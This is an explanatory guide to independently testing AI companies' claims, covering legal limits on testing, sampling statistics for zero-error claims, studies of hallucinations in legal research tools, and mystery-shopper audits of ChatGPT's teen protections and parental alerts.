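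One objection is cost, since few deployers will pay $300,000 to substantiate one claim on a website unless a law or a large customer demands it. Another is secrecy. Auditors who see trade secrets and security weaknesses can't publish everything they find, so the public may get only a summary. Brundage and colleagues suggest secure rooms, confidentiality agreements and fuller reports for boards and regulators. These measures protect the company's secrets, but ordinary readers still have to trust the auditor.

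That makes the auditor's independence more important, and auditors who depend on the company for fees have a reason to be lenient. The proposal includes waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, as well as disclosure of financial ties. From the third level up, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditors. Several of the proposal's authors work at organisations that already evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so may benefit if demand for audits grows. The distinctions between levels still help anyone reading an audit, because a report that omits the auditors' access and fees can seem more reassuring than it should.

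### When a company's terms forbid the test

Many useful tests break the rules that users accept when they open an account. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require accurate registration details, so a mystery shopper who gives a false birth date breaches them. They also forbid users to extract output automatically or bypass safety measures, so testers breach them by collecting answers with a script or getting past a filter. OpenAI can suspend or close the account. Its developer interface has separate business terms, and users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have their own version, so testers should save the terms that apply to them with the claim they are testing.

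Those terms vary between companies and can be hard to find. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five had rules against platform abuse, which often included breaching guardrails. Google's rules were scattered across several documents. Lawsuits would be heard in Texas under xAI's terms and in Hangzhou under DeepSeek's. The paper found that vague wording leaves researchers unsure whether legitimate work is allowed.

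A company can stop research without going to court. Volunteers for New York University's Ad Observatory project installed a browser extension that copied the political adverts they saw on Facebook, along with information about why Facebook had shown them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts and cut off their access to its advertising data tools. It said that the extension collected data without permission, and cited its privacy obligations under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An FTC official replied that the order didn't prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

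The researchers needed Facebook's cooperation even though the volunteers had chosen to share what they saw. AI testers similarly depend on the cooperation of the company they are testing. A team that relies on one account may lose it halfway through a study, so it should export its records as it goes. Opening new accounts to get around a ban is riskier than continuing to use an account the company has not objected to, because a ban is an explicit refusal of access.

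### US computer-misuse law

Breaking a company's terms is not necessarily a crime. The main US federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Researchers long worried that prosecutors would treat any breach of a website's terms as unauthorised access.

In *Sandvig v. Barr*, researchers wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers to test whether hiring websites discriminated, but the sites' terms prohibited false information. In March 2020, a federal district court in Washington, D.C., held that violating a consumer website's terms would not in itself violate the access provisions of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The court dismissed the case as moot because the planned research would not be a crime.

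A district court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the Supreme Court moved in the same direction a year later. In *Van Buren v. United States*, it ruled that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not exceeded authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. The Court did not decide whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or whether only a technical barrier can.

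The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop bringing charges under the Act for "good faith" security research, according to CyberScoop. The department also said that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites would not by itself justify federal charges. That is reassuring for mystery shoppers, but the policy binds only federal prosecutors, and the department could change it. It also doesn't stop a company from suing for breach of contract or affect state or foreign law.

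The policy also fits some AI tests poorly. Asking a legal chatbot 200 questions to count its false citations may not qualify as security research, although it is much less intrusive than breaking into a server to show that it is insecure, which clearly does qualify.

### Safe harbours for researchers

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who follow certain rules. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking AI companies for one, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers from some liability, and a technical one, which would protect them from penalties such as losing an account. In return, researchers would have to protect privacy and avoid causing harm. The technical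 safe harbour matters because a company that promises not to sue researchers could still close their accounts, as Facebook did to the Ad Observatory's researchers.

Some companies have partly adopted the proposed safe harbour. AI as Normal Technology reported in 2024 that OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its developer interface but made no explicit legal promise. IBM (2025) protects good-faith testing of a "security flaw or vulnerability", which might not include testing whether a chatbot tells the truth.

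HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes in which outsiders report security flaws, published a broader framework in January 2026. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action and grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms. They also agree to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. Adoption is optional for HackerOne's customers, so a company on its customer list may not have adopted the framework.

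The framework covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, which is a problem for tests of deployers. A bank that adopts it, for example, can allow attacks on its own chatbot but can't waive the rules of the company that supplies the model. A researcher who wants full protection may need permission from both. Even then, a safe harbour protects only the methods it describes, so researchers may want to ask in writing about any doubtful method before the test begins.

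### Adults posing as children

Checking protections for teenagers usually means creating an account with a false age. Researchers could recruit real teenagers instead, but that would expose them to the material the protection is meant to block. Adult testers are the better choice for most studies, even though they break rules requiring accurate registration. An ethics committee should review the plan beforehand and ask whether the team could learn the same thing with less deception.

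The test can still affect real people. If an app alerts parents to signs of self-harm, the "parent" must be another member of the team, and the testers need to know whether a message might also reach a human moderator or the emergency services. They should keep the fictional child out of conversations with real users. (How to make the persona believable is a matter for the design of test accounts.)

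An investigator who gets an image generator to produce sexual pictures of a child may have committed a serious crime, and good intentions are not a reliable defence. In November 2025 the British government proposed a law that would let authorised testers check whether AI models can produce such images. Testers without such authorisation should use legal substitutes, such as checking whether the system refuses requests for clearly adult, fictional subjects, and accept that the result will not fully establish whether it can produce sexual images of children.

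### Disclosing dangerous findings

A tester who finds a serious flaw usually tells the company privately first and gives it time to fix the problem. In software security, 90 days is a common deadline. The published report can then describe the failure and how much effort it took to produce, while leaving out the exact prompt that would let readers repeat it. Leaving out the prompt makes the result harder to check, so the tester can give the full record to an independent researcher or regulator who can confirm it.

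Publishing is sometimes safer than waiting. If a chatbot is giving voters the wrong registration deadline a week before the real one, the tester should publish the correct date immediately. Anyone can get the wrong answer without a secret method, and more people rely on it each day the tester waits.

Early notice can also spoil a later test, because the company can fix its chatbot's answers to the questions it has seen. Proof News gave the companies its six questions a month before asking them again on the consumer chatbots, so a pass could have reflected a patch made for the reporters. The failures of ChatGPT and Claude were stronger evidence, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already seen the questions. For a fair retest, the tester needs to withhold some comparable questions.

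## Sampled tests of claims of zero error

When a tester checks a zero-error claim on a sample of ordinary uses, the result depends on how the tester picked the cases and how reliably the cases were scored.

### Choosing the cases

The ideal sample is a random draw from all customer queries. A vendor could take one from its logs, but outsiders almost never can. Outsiders can instead ask users to donate a month of queries, draw questions from public documents such as court filings, or write the questions themselves. Donated queries come closest to ordinary use, although volunteers may not resemble other customers. Questions written by the tester can cover rare situations, but the overall failure rate then depends partly on how many of them are hard.

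Suppose a tool fails on 5% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 22.5%, while a test with nine easy questions for every hard one gives 8.5%. Testers should publish a failure rate for each type of question, so that readers can weight the rates by how often each type comes up in their own work.

The plan also has to cover test cases that go wrong. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three legal research tools, ChatGPT and human lawyers. Two of the tools returned nothing on a few questions because of technical faults. Vals AI also discovered, after the vendors had cut off its access, that one question named the wrong jurisdiction. It dropped that question for everyone, including the lawyers and the three AI products that had identified the mistake. A tester who drops questions from only one product's results after reading the answers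 can raise or lower that product's failure rate by choosing which ones to drop.

### What a clean run supports

A system that fails at rate p passes all n independent cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a tester sees at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a system fails on average once in 1,000 cases, 100 tests have a 9.5% chance of finding a failure, 1,000 tests have a 63% chance, and 3,000 have a 95% chance. A tester who only wants to refute the claim that a system never fails can use the same calculation to decide how many cases to run. If they suspect a failure rate of about 1 in 50, 150 cases give a 95% chance of finding a failure.

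The upper bound of about 3/n after a clean run comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. Testers who always use this method will set the bound too low at most one time in twenty.

A vendor with 300 clean tests, and so a bound of 1%, has no basis for advertising "zero errors", or even "99.9% accurate".

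Supporting a claim of a very low error rate takes a very large sample. Before it settled with the state of Texas, the medical AI company Pieces Technologies advertised a severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000. Supporting that claim would take about 300,000 tests (3/0.00001) with no severe hallucinations. If a clinician needed five minutes to check each output, the checking would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work.

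Even a product that meets such a claim would often fail at least once during the test. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 200,000, half the advertised maximum. The product would fail 1.5 times on average in 300,000 cases, with only a 22% chance of no failures. So the tester should plan for a few failures. One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. With one failure, the tester would need roughly 474,000 cases to support a rate below 1 in 100,000.

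### Why 1,000 prompts can count as 64

This arithmetic assumes independent cases, and prompts to an AI system often aren't independent. Prompts from one account share whatever the product remembers about that user, and often a model version, topic and writing style. If one fails, the others are more likely to fail too.

Statisticians describe this with a within-group correlation, ρ, which is 0 when results within a group are unrelated and 1 when they are always identical. Suppose a tester runs m prompts on an account, and each result has variance σ². The sum of the results has variance mσ², plus ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the account's average:

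σ²/m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, which measures how much larger the variance is than it would be with independent prompts. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

With 20 accounts, 50 prompts on each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. The 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 64 independent ones. A clean run then supports an upper bound of nearly 5%, when a tester who ignored the correlation would have reported 0.3%. (Putting an effective sample size into 3/n is an approximation, but it is much better than ignoring the problem.)

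Sending more prompts from the same accounts hardly helps. A million prompts from those 20 accounts would count as only about 67 independent prompts. The original 1,000 prompts, spread over 200 accounts, would count as about 455.

A tester can't estimate ρ from a run with no failures, because every result is the same. They have to use a value from an earlier test that had some failures, or assume a cautious one.

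In practice, errors do cluster in the same answers. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight research systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to a language model. They split each answer into separate factual claims and checked each one. In one system, built on a small Llama model, 17.9% of claims about a French-language civil code were unsupported or wrong. With an average of about six claims per answer, roughly two answers in three would have contained at least one such claim if the claims had failed independently, but only 46% did.

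The error rate also depends on what is counted. When Das and colleagues asked AI systems about the EU's data protection law, one system built on GPT-5 hallucinated in 1.5% of its claims but in 20% of its answers, which averaged 18 claims each. A vendor could therefore advertise a much lower rate than a critic could publish from the same results. The tester should use the unit in the company's own wording. For a promise about citations, that means reporting the error rate per citation.

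### Scorers that make mistakes

Reading outputs is slow, so testers often use software or another language model to decide whether each output failed. When failures are rare, the scorer can easily make more mistakes than the product being tested.

Suppose a product fails on 0.1% of 10,000 outputs. An automatic scorer catches 95% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the good outputs.

| | Real failures | Good outputs | Total |
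|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 99.9 | 109.4 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 9,890.1 | 9,890.6 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The tester gets about 10 true flags and 100 false ones. Publishing the raw count would give a failure rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. The same scorer's flags would be more reliable on a product that failed more often. If 20% of outputs failed, 96% of the flags would be right.

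People therefore have to confirm every flag before anyone publishes a failure. In this example, they would read about 109 outputs instead of 10,000.

Checking a scorer's flags doesn't reveal the failures it missed. To measure those, a tester can plant known errors and see how many the scorer finds. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, did this for AI systems that check legal citations. They took excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them, including nonexistent cases, altered quotations and wrong page numbers. They also added language models' statements about what courts had decided. An agent built on GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but 40.8% of its flags were right. Claude Code, a commercial agent running Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were right. Both would probably have a larger share of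 false flags on real documents with fewer errors.

Some of the false flags came from gaps in a database. For 132 genuine citations in the test, a lookup in CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions, found nothing. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as errors, and the GPT-5 agent flagged 25%. A person who assumes a citation is fake because a lookup did not find it will make the same mistake.

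A zero-failure result is also weaker evidence if the scorer misses failures. If the scorer finds a share s of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(sn). With the GPT-5 agent as scorer, finding no failures in 300 outputs would give an upper bound of about 1.2%. For wrong page numbers, of which the agent caught only 52.8%, the bound would be 1.9%.

Even careful scorers will get wrong results if their answer key has errors. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance laws in the US states. The answer key came from a compilation that government attorneys spend more than six months preparing. STARA, a tool that some of the researchers had helped build, scored 83%. The researchers then read the statutes behind its apparent errors and found that the attorneys had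 missed many of the laws STARA had listed. After corrections, STARA scored 92%, so about half of its apparent errors were errors in the key. The researchers made these corrections only for STARA, so a fair comparison with the other tools has to use the original 83%.

### The Stanford study of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues ran the fullest sampled test of claims that a legal AI tool doesn't hallucinate. They tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, all of which use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and compared them with GPT-4 without a legal database.

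Of the 202 preregistered questions, 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice papers, and 70 concerned differences between jurisdictions or recent changes in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and the other 22 had a false premise. The researchers took 40 questions word for word from existing collections and wrote or adapted the rest. They pasted every question into the legal tools' chat windows by hand.

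GPT-4 received the questions through its developer interface, with an instruction to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. This instruction may have made GPT-4 guess more often, which would make the legal tools look better by comparison.

The scorers first decided whether an answer was correct, incorrect or a refusal. They counted an incomplete answer as correct if it contained nothing false. They then checked whether correct answers were "grounded", meaning that valid legal sources supported the main statements. One example is the question of whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. "Yes", with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, is correct and grounded. "Yes", with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is correct but "misgrounded". "Yes" with no citation is correct but "ungrounded".

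Magesh and colleagues called an answer hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and incomplete if it was a refusal or ungrounded. They counted an answer as accurate only if it was correct and grounded.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Between 17% and 20% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |

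GPT-4, a general chatbot, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The legal tools hallucinated less often, but their rates were still far above zero. Assuming the questions are independent, the 95% confidence intervals for those rates are about 12% to 22% for Lexis+ AI and about 27% to 40% for Westlaw.

The tools were more accurate on false-premise questions than on any other type, so these questions, which a vendor would be most likely to call traps, don't explain the error rates. Westlaw's higher error rate may be partly due to the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and so contained more statements that could be wrong.

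Many of the errors would be hard to notice without reading the cited case. Lexis+ AI described a rule as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the US Supreme Court had held in one case, and wrote that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed another US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do. The causes differed between the products. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations in Lexis+ AI. Reasoning errors, such as misreading a correctly retrieved case, contributed to 61% of those in Westlaw's tool, and better search alone would not fix them.

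People scored all the answers. When a fourth scorer checked 48 of them, the two labels matched on 41. Two people choosing labels at random would sometimes agree, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). The result was 0.77, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on a little over a third of the answers. Seven disagreements in 48 could shift a 17% error rate by a few points, but not bring it down to zero. The study also prints 16 errors by Lexis+ AI and Westlaw with explanations, so any lawyer can look up the cases.

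Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions to test vendors' claims that RAG had solved the problem of hallucinations. A hard test is fair for that purpose. They don't present their percentages as the rate at which lawyers encounter hallucinations, and it would be a mistake to tell a law firm that 17% of its own Lexis+ AI answers were false.

### The vendors' objections

Jeff Pfeifer of LexisNexis told LawNext that the researchers had never contacted the company and that its own analysis found a much lower rate of hallucination. LawNext's report gives no figure from that analysis, so readers can't compare it with the study. Pfeifer also objected that the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly than the company does. The objection is fair if the company promised only that linked citations lead to real cases, because the 17% is the share of answers that were faulty.

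The first version of the study drew a complaint that it had tested the wrong Thomson Reuters product. LawNext also pointed out that the study had quoted a company executive's remark that RAG reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero", but the remark was about the Westlaw tool. Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker then gave the Westlaw tool a question from one of the study's published failures. The question wrongly assumed that Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, and the tool corrected the mistake.

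Lambert's result is compatible with the 33% failure rate in the revised study, because a tool that fails a third of the time will pass a single randomly chosen question two times in three. The researchers ran the revised study's questions on the Westlaw tool between 23 and 27 May 2024.

Thomson Reuters also wanted researchers to set benchmarks and definitions "in partnership with those working in the industry". Vendors could help testers avoid testing the wrong product, but they would also gain a say in what counts as a failure. A tester who consults vendors should therefore publish the vendors' requests and which ones it accepted.

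The study's age is now a bigger problem than any of these objections. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study came before LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel that August. The results are good evidence about the products the companies sold in spring 2024 but weak evidence about their current ones.

### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

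The two largest vendors have mostly stayed out of later comparisons. LexisNexis withdrew from Vals AI's first legal benchmark in February 2025. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that a major upgrade had made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate". For the October 2025 research test, LawNext (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and that vLex withdrew before publication. Vals AI lets any vendor withdraw before publication. The published scores therefore come only from companies that accepted publication, and may overstate the performance of the industry as a whole.

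Vals AI put 200 questions from law firms to Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing which product had written it. The legal tools scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. Scorers could give partial credit, so these figures don't mean that about 20% of answers were hallucinated. Lawyers working without generative AI scored 69% on a combined measure of accuracy, sources and presentation, compared with 74% to 78% for the AI products. The lawyers lost some points for brevity, but human research also contains errors. Vals AI discloses that at least one of the companies whose products it tested is its customer.

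Afane and colleagues tested Westlaw and LexisNexis products on a narrower task. Both companies advertise AI features that survey the law of all fifty states. On the unemployment insurance questions, Westlaw's was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI's 64%. Westlaw's tool reported 596 laws that were not in the attorneys' answer key, while Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws that were in it. Some of the 596 may be real laws that the attorneys missed. Westlaw also limits queries to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it. A lawyer asking an ordinary question about one state might get better results.

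The RAG systems that Das and colleagues built for research hallucinated in 8% to 48% of answers, depending on the model, the search method and the body of law. Some of the detailed results look unreliable. For several systems, the count of only those claims that the evidence contradicts is higher than the count that also includes unsupported claims, which should be impossible.

General chatbots have improved since 2023, but not steadily. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were to nonexistent cases or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release in 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These figures don't count citations to real cases that don't support the point, so the full error rates are higher.

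A test can also miss errors if it always offers the right answer. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) used multiple-choice questions about what a cited case had decided. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the correct answer with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the right choice. Six generative models still picked a wrong case description between 38% and 86% of the time. Most were inexpensive and all ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so stronger models might do better. Accepting the best model's answer only when another model agreed cut wrong picks from 18.4% of all questions to 9.4%, but people then had to review 12.7% of the questions even though the right answer was among the options.

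Court records are another kind of evidence. According to Demir, Damien Charlotin's database listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations on 19 October 2026, including 1,264 from that year. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real source for something it did not support. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, but some involve professional tools. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) describes an April ruling in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. In October, another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

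These cases can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with the same tools without errors. The number of known cases also depends on how hard judges and opponents look for errors. One confirmed case can still refute an absolute claim if the investigator has the tool's original output and can rule out a mistake by the lawyer.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly, measure different tasks and can't show a lawyer how a tool will perform on the matter at hand. Of the tests described here, only the Stanford study, run in spring 2024, measured hallucinations in the general research assistants of both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. A law firm that wants a current figure could give a tool 200 randomly chosen questions from the firm's past research and have lawyers check the answers. If the true rate were still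 near 17%, the firm's estimate would usually fall within about five percentage points of it.

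## Test accounts and mystery shoppers

Sampling ordinary queries is a poor way to test a claim about a safety feature. An alert to parents matters only when a child is in danger, and a thousand random chats might include no such case. Testers therefore create the situation themselves, using accounts that look like ordinary customer accounts to the company.

By the early 1940s, American businesses were sending undercover customers, or mystery shoppers, into shops and banks to check whether staff were honest. Fair-housing groups later sent pairs of testers, alike except for race, to the same landlords. One tester learns little from being told that a flat is taken, but if the landlord then tells the other tester that it is still available, the pair has evidence of discrimination.

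Testers hide their identity because a company that knew which accounts were theirs could change the settings or correct the answers to their prompts. The secrecy is often partial. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, asks a company for information before testing its product, according to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. The company can then guess that a test is coming, but not which accounts to watch.

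### Designing the accounts and scripts

The tester starts by listing what the company advertises. For *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025), researchers collected 352 press releases and safety blog posts that YouTube, TikTok, Meta and Snapchat published between 2019 and 2024. The company may already have published a shorter list. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, a 2025 test of Instagram, began with 53 entries on Meta's page of safety tools. The researchers dropped four that were not mainly about safety and two for methodological reasons, then tested the other 47.

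Testers next create user profiles. The Instagram testers used three: a teenager who explores the app and sometimes tries to get around its restrictions, a parent who supervises the teenager, and a stranger who wants to reach the teenager. Testing a chatbot requires a fuller persona, because the conversation depends on what the user reveals. One of Common Sense Media's personas was a 17-year-old who had been through residential treatment for an eating disorder and wanted support for eating less before a competition.

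The tester then creates accounts that match except for the one thing under study. Instagram, for example, advertises a prompt that asks users to reconsider a hurtful comment. Researchers had one teen account bully another, and no prompt appeared. Duffy reports in *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* that Instagram said the prompt isn't designed to appear when the two users follow each other. A tester could check whether this explains the result by comparing a pair of accounts that follow each other with a pair that don't.

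Each account follows a script. Some scripts cover ordinary use, and others cover a teenager or stranger who is determined to get past the protection. Results from the two kinds of script need separate totals. Each script also has to include something that is certain to trigger the feature if it works. Meta argued that some features in a later audit looked "missing" only because the testers hadn't encountered anything that would trigger them, such as a post that needed a warning screen. Testers can avoid this dispute by first finding a post that shows the warning on another account.

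Tests need some prompts that should *not* set off the protection, because otherwise a chatbot that attached a hotline number to every answer would get a perfect score. Common Sense Media included 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that its clinical experts thought needed no crisis resource, and ChatGPT offered one in reply to 27 of them.

Testers should record the whole screen and note the account's age, plan and settings, the app version and the time of each message. For linked accounts, they should also note when parent and child connected. The Instagram team kept unedited screen recordings and noted the phone's software version.

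Whoever scores the transcripts should not know which account or condition each one came from. A colleague can shuffle the transcripts and remove names and dates. This works less well when the product's style has changed. For example, ChatGPT's messages to teenagers became about half as long after OpenAI launched its teen mode, so a scorer could often guess which transcripts came later. Narrow questions such as "Does the answer name a hotline?" help because they leave less room for a scorer's expectations than "Is the answer good?"

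A second team should repeat the test with the same written scripts but its own accounts. Reporters have done this for several youth studies. New York Times journalists replicated many findings of a 2026 audit of social media apps, according to The Star's *Many child safety features on social apps don't work, report finds* (2026). A radio newsroom repeated an earlier study of ChatGPT and confirmed some of its claims, according to KIRO 7's *Tech Talk*.

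### ChatGPT before and after its teen mode

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a mode with its own filters, instructions and interface. ChatGPT switches to it when a user is, or seems to be, between 13 and 17. Common Sense Media had been testing ChatGPT's existing protections for teenagers since July. Its Youth AI Safety Institute ran the same prompts again between 25 August and 28 September for its report *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The two rounds used more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half of them before the launch.

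Several protections worked. In both rounds, ChatGPT refused every direct request for romantic or sexual roleplay. It generally did not provide self-harm methods or plans for restrictive eating. On one 13-year-old's account, it declined to help hide signs of an eating disorder from a parent and repeatedly told the user to tell her mother and see a doctor. The clinical reviewers judged much of the crisis advice sound.

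ChatGPT did less well at directing teenagers to outside help. Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists marked 201 of 390 mental health prompts as warranting a crisis resource. The table shows how often ChatGPT's answers to those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds contained each kind of help.

| The answer included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
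| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed 26% of the warranted referrals. Common Sense Media did not count advice to talk to a trusted adult as a referral, so a missed referral doesn't mean that ChatGPT ignored the problem. The teen mode gave that advice more often than before.

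The evidence that the teen mode made referrals worse is mixed. The drop from 77% to 74% is about six prompts, which could easily be chance. Hotline referrals fell by more, but the change varied by subject. The rate fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts and rose from 4% to 58% on substance use prompts. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the teen mode. Common Sense Media also did not calculate how often its scorers agreed. The prompts came from a small number of accounts, so they provide less information than the same number of independent prompts would.

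OpenAI disputes the finding. Fried (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*, reports without giving figures that the company's own larger-scale data show that more hotline resources appeared for under-18 users over the period. Both accounts could be true, because the total can also rise if ChatGPT shows more hotlines to teenagers who don't need them. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would have to publish the share of genuine crisis conversations in which a hotline appeared.

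Some of the other complaints are about what a feature should do. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in a tutoring mode. A teenager can leave that mode by deleting a tag from the message, and in the test ChatGPT then completed every assignment. But OpenAI's help page describes Study Hours as controlling how new chats start, and the company confirmed to Fried that it meant to let teenagers leave the mode. A parent may well want a lock, but OpenAI had not promised one on that page.

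### Why new accounts received no alerts

A parent who links their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when OpenAI's systems flag signs of suicide, self-harm or violence. OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders on 10 September. To find out what triggers an alert, Common Sense Media created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent account. Testers posing as four teenagers in crisis then talked to ChatGPT for five minutes to an hour. Every conversation included explicit disclosures, and no parent account received an alert.

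The longer tests produced four alerts. An account that sent 990 prompts over several weeks before the launch triggered two, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it. A second account, which sent 450 prompts after the launch, also triggered two, each within an hour of testing on the relevant topic. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history, not on the severity of what a teenager writes.

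That explanation fits the results, but the new and old accounts differed in other ways too. The new accounts were free, while the alerts came on paid accounts. The old accounts also had many more chances to trigger an alert. Psychiatrists had marked 792 prompts from those accounts as warranting a crisis resource, and there was about one alert for every 200 such prompts. Suppose account history made no difference and each crisis prompt had a 1 in 200 chance of triggering an alert. If twelve new accounts had each sent 40 crisis prompts (an invented number), the chance of no alerts at all would have been about 1 in 11.

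A third explanation came from OpenAI, which told Common Sense Media that parent and teen accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that the company called the findings inaccurate because the bulk of the testing "may have begun and concluded" before the parental controls were active. Common Sense Media checked its records, found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for more, and stood by its interpretation.

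OpenAI's objection undermines the results from the first group. The accounts linked for longer are better evidence that the alerts fail, provided the three hours had passed before the conversations began. Common Sense Media doesn't say whether they had, or how many accounts were in each group. The delay is also a problem in itself. OpenAI updated its help page to mention it only after seeing the findings, so parents who linked accounts before then would not have known that the alerts might not work for the first three hours.

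In November 2025 the Family Online Safety Institute tested OpenAI's earlier parental controls with a simulated teen account and found that enforcement was delayed, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. This gave testers some warning that timing could matter.

New accounts can therefore make a working feature look broken. Accounts that have spent weeks discussing crises can make it look more effective than it is for most teenagers, few of whom use ChatGPT that way. A more typical teenager might ask homework questions for months and then disclose a crisis for the first time. Common Sense Media suspects that this teenager is no better protected than a new user, but neither of its groups of accounts closely matched that pattern of use.

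A better test would use three groups of accounts on the same plan, all linked for at least a day. One group would be new, another would have two weeks of conversations about homework and hobbies, and the last would have two weeks of conversations about distress. Testers would then run the same crisis script on every account on the same day. Alerts only in the last group would support Common Sense Media's explanation, while alerts in all three would point to the linking delay. Each group would need a fair number of accounts, because even if none of twelve accounts triggered an alert, the true chance of one could still be as high as 22%.

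Account age also affects tests of age prediction. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can estimate when a user who registered as an adult is really a child. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, mentioning middle school, puberty and being 13. ChatGPT didn't move any of the accounts to the teen mode, even though it acknowledged the user's age in its replies. OpenAI told Fried that a prediction can take up to two weeks and that these users get some extra protection in the meantime. The test shows that a child can spend a week outside the teen mode after stating their age, but it can't show that ChatGPT would never have moved them.

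### Two audits of social media apps

Researchers have used the same method to test more features in social media apps. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, ran the first round of the 2025 Instagram test in March. Cybersecurity for Democracy, a university research group, worked with him on a second round in June and July. They tested teen accounts when they were new and again after two weeks, and gave each of the 47 tools a colour rating.

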